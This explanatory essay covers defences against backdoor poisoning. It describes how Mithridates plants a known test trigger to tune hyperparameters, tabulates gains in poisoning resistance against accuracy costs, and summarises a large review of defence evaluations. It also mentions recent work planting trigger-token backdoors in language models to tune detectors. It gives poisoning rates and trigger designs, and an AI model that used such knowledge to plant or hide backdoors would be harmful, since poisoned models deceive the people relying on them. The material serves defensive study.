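Defenders can't measure robustness to a trigger they don't know, so *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) proposes that they plant a backdoor with a known trigger and tune against that instead.

The test backdoor is deliberately easy to learn. It places a random pattern over 5% of each poisoned input and assigns a fixed label. On a CIFAR-10 image, 5% is about 154 of the 3,072 colour values, typically a strip about five pixels high in one colour channel. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that attackers have no use for larger triggers, because patches covering 2% to 10% of an image can fool an unpoisoned model. A realistic backdoor should have a smaller or subtler trigger, which a network should need more poisoned images to learn.

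The resistance point is the poisoning rate at which a backdoor starts to work well. To find it, the defender trains at increasing rates $p$ and plots attack success $S(p)$. The exact definition is the inflection point of this curve, where the rise stops accelerating. For simplicity, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the rate $p^\circ$ at which attack success is halfway between its lowest and highest values:

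$$S(p^\circ) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(S(0) + S(1)\big)$$

The printed formula has a minus sign instead of a plus, apparently by mistake, since the text describes a midpoint. The test backdoor's resistance point was 0.006%, or three images, with ordinary settings on CIFAR-10.

The full procedure has two searches and two audits:

1. Search for hyperparameters that give high clean accuracy. This stage trained 99 models.
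2. Plant the test backdoor at rates from 0.001% to 1%, and find the resistance point.
3. Plant it at twice that rate and search again, now for high clean accuracy and low attack success together. This stage trained 360 models.
4. Measure the new resistance point on test images that neither search used.

If the rate in the third step is below the resistance point, hardly any model learns the backdoor, so the search has no differences to compare. If the rate is far above that point, resisting the backdoor lowers accuracy too much. After the last step, the defender trains the final model on the original data, without the test backdoor.

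The second search produces a set of settings in which none dominates another. To choose among them, a defender can maximise

$$\alpha \cdot \text{clean accuracy} - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{attack success}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta_\star}{\Delta + \Delta_\star}$$

where $\Delta$ is the accuracy the defender would give up for a fall of $\Delta_\star$ in attack success. Giving up 3 points for a fall of 100 makes $\alpha$ about 0.97, so one point of accuracy counts as much as 33 points of attack success. The defence effectiveness rating in BackdoorBench, by contrast, fixes the exchange at one for one. In the invented table, this formula selects weight 5, provided that the test backdoor responds to the weight as the real one does.

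The training data may already contain a real backdoor, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed no interference between backdoors with different triggers. If the test trigger works without them poisoning any data, because it matches the real one or happens to fool the model, they generate a new trigger.

### Gains in resistance and their cost

The results cover four image tasks and one language task, RTE, in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. The example counts are the published percentages multiplied by each training set's size.

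| Task | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 3.4× |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3× |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 2.5× |
| RTE | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 3.9× |

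The search raised the resistance point on every task but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The resistance points are still small in absolute terms. On CIFAR-10, a fivefold gain means the attacker needs 16 images instead of three for the easiest backdoor.

Clean accuracy falls quickly with larger gains in resistance. With a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, tripling the resistance point lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and raising it 9.4 times lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. Raising it almost fiftyfold lowered accuracy by 42.4 points, and the resulting model misclassified more than half of the clean images.

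Average accuracy also doesn't show which images the model classifies less accurately in exchange for the extra resistance. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10's training set, the high-resistance settings lowered accuracy on cats, as we would expect for a rare group from the delivery-van example.

They estimated how much of the variation in each result came from each hyperparameter alone. For clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the choice of optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) accounted for 36% and the share of deliberately randomised labels for 10%. No single hyperparameter dominated for resistance. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, accounted for 7%, randomised labels for 6%, and batch size, learning rate and optimiser for 5% each. The individual contributions of all nine hyperparameters add up to only 37%, so most of the variation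 in resistance presumably comes from combinations of them. Varying only the consistency weight could therefore miss the best settings.

Randomised labels were the only regulariser in this search that acted on labels, and the search did not include a consistency term. A defender could add the consistency weight to the search without changing the procedure, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

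### From the test backdoor to real attacks

The method is only useful if settings that resist the test backdoor also resist real ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov checked this on CIFAR-10 with four other attacks, which they strengthened so that each needed less poison:

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Poisoned images at the resistance point | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test backdoor | 89.3% → 86.5% | 3 → 16 | 5.3× |
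| Clean-label attack | 89.8% → 86.3% | 9 → 33 | 3.7× |
| Target class depends on true class | 89.3% → 86.0% | 27 → 72 | 2.7× |
| Single pixel | 89.6% → 87.1% | 97 → 294 | 3.0× |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 89.2% → 86.1% | 128 → 388 | 3.0× |

The assumption held in these tests. All four attacks needed more poison than the test backdoor, and the new settings made all four harder, though by smaller factors. But the evidence comes from one dataset and one network design, trained for only ten epochs. Training with noisy-label methods often lasts hundreds of epochs, which gives a network more time to memorise rare examples.

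The tests also included no label-only attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explicitly exclude triggers that occur naturally in clean data, and the generated triggers of Xu and colleagues are close to that category. It is unknown whether resistance to a planted patch is any indication of resistance to those attacks.

With consistency regularisation, we can infer that a setting chosen using a planted trigger might not work against the attacker's trigger. For example, a defender who plants a small corner patch, which crops often remove, might choose a view-consistency weight that does nothing against a pattern covering the whole image. The strip in *Mithridates* is a better trigger to plant, because a crop that shifts the image by up to four pixels can't completely remove a strip five pixels high.

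The poisoning rate is the other problem. On CIFAR-10, the second search plants only six poisoned images, too few to fill each other's neighbourhoods. A high weight on neighbour consistency could therefore look helpful in the search but reinforce a backdoor at 5% poisoning. A defender should also run the planted test at the highest poisoning rate the model needs to withstand.

Lachnit and Karame also object that the method assumes an attacker who doesn't react to the chosen settings. In federated learning, the attacker knows the honest participants' settings and can tune the malicious training in response. An attacker who only poisons data has less control, but could still choose the trigger and poisoning rate with the consistency weight in mind. Their results also show that protection varies by attack. Raising the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest success rate the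 attacker could reach by 52 points for one attack, but by only 4 for another.

Recent work has returned to planting backdoors to tune detectors for language models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) fine-tunes clean and poisoned copies of the model under inspection, then chooses the penalty weight that detects the most poisoned copies while keeping false alarms below 10%. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reuses the idea for a backdoor that makes answers longer. Both plant a pair of meaningless tokens as the trigger, so the chosen weight could work less well for other kinds of trigger.

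### How researchers tune and test defences

A defender can rarely learn from published results how to choose a setting. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They found that researchers had set most hyperparameters by experiment, without a clear strategy for unfamiliar conditions. If researchers tuned on the same attacks they used in the final evaluation, their reported results are too optimistic, because a real defender can't tune against the attack.

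The review also found that most papers don't discuss how the defence affects a model when there is no attack. About 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report clean accuracy, while roughly 65% and 80% report attack success.

The experiments show why both are necessary. The table gives CIFAR-100 results averaged over four networks and several attacks. Without poisoned data or a defence, the networks average 79.9% clean accuracy.

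| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB (plants a defensive backdoor) | 71.6% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| NAD (distils from a fine-tuned copy) | 68.3% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Trap and Replace (replaces part of the network) | 55.3% | 26.7% | 17.5% |
| Metasift (selects a clean subset) | 12.6% | 8.3% | 68.3% |
| AIBD (inspired by adversarial attacks) | 3.6% | 0.0% | 23.1% |

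AIBD blocks the attack completely at 0.5% poisoning, but it also makes the classifier useless. The ranking of methods by attack success also changes with the poisoning rate. Metasift has the second-lowest attack success at 0.5% and by far the highest at 20%.

The dataset matters just as much. With the same default settings, Metasift kept about 71% clean accuracy on ImageNet and held average attack success below 2%. Trap and Replace depended similarly on the network. On CIFAR-100, its average attack success was about 7% with a DenseNet-121 and 51% with a vision transformer. Abad and colleagues did not tune any defence, and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they could be. So these results are good evidence that default settings don't transfer, but they don't reliably show which defence is best.

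A result on ImageNet illustrates the need for an attack-success floor. After NAD, models trained on *unpoisoned* data had an average attack success rate of 50% and a clean accuracy of 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. These models had probably collapsed to predicting a single class, which happened to be the target class in half of the runs. At 5% poisoning, the attack success rate was also 50%. Without the unpoisoned runs, that rate would suggest that the backdoor had partly survived.

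Single runs are also unreliable. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence, with a patch trigger at 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. Because the defender can observe only clean accuracy, tuning by it makes results seem more repeatable than they are.

### A test for the consistency weight

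These problems suggest a concrete experiment for a view or neighbour consistency method:

1. Choose the weight first, using a planted trigger and a trusted validation set. Record it, along with the warm-up and augmentation settings, before running any other attack.
2. Train at six weights including zero, and report clean accuracy and attack success for each. Give the zero-weight baseline the same tuning effort.
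3. Attack with at least four kinds of poison: a patch that a crop can remove, a pattern over the whole image, a clean-label attack and a label-only attack.
4. Use several poisoning rates, such as 0.3%, 1% and 5%.
5. Train at every weight on unpoisoned data too. Those models give the cost in clean accuracy, and applying each trigger to them gives the attack-success floor.
6. Repeat everything with at least five random seeds and report the spread.

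A conclusion drawn from only one trigger or poisoning rate could be reversed under another. Wu and colleagues varied the main hyperparameter of NAD, whose distillation term is loosely related to a consistency term. Too much weight on that term severely reduced clean accuracy, but without it the blended-pattern backdoor remained. The poisoning rate can matter just as much. When they ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on a clean-label attack, none of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned at a 5% rate, but all 500 were at 10%.

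Choosing the weight without knowing the trigger makes the experiment a test of what a defender could achieve. For each attack, the report should compare the weight chosen in advance with the best weight in hindsight. If weight 5 leaves 35% attack success where weight 8 would have left 5% at the same accuracy, the method works, but the selection procedure picked too low a weight. The backdoor's final strength has to be measured on the trained model, because detecting wrong labels better doesn't always weaken the backdoor.

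The design takes 390 training runs, because each combination of six weights and five seeds is run on twelve poisoned datasets and one clean one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 8 to 10 minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model for ten epochs on a desktop GPU. At the 250 epochs that Iscen used, 390 runs would take roughly 60 days on one such GPU, or somewhat longer with the extra computation for a second view. Abad and colleagues used more than 170 days of computing time for their comparison.
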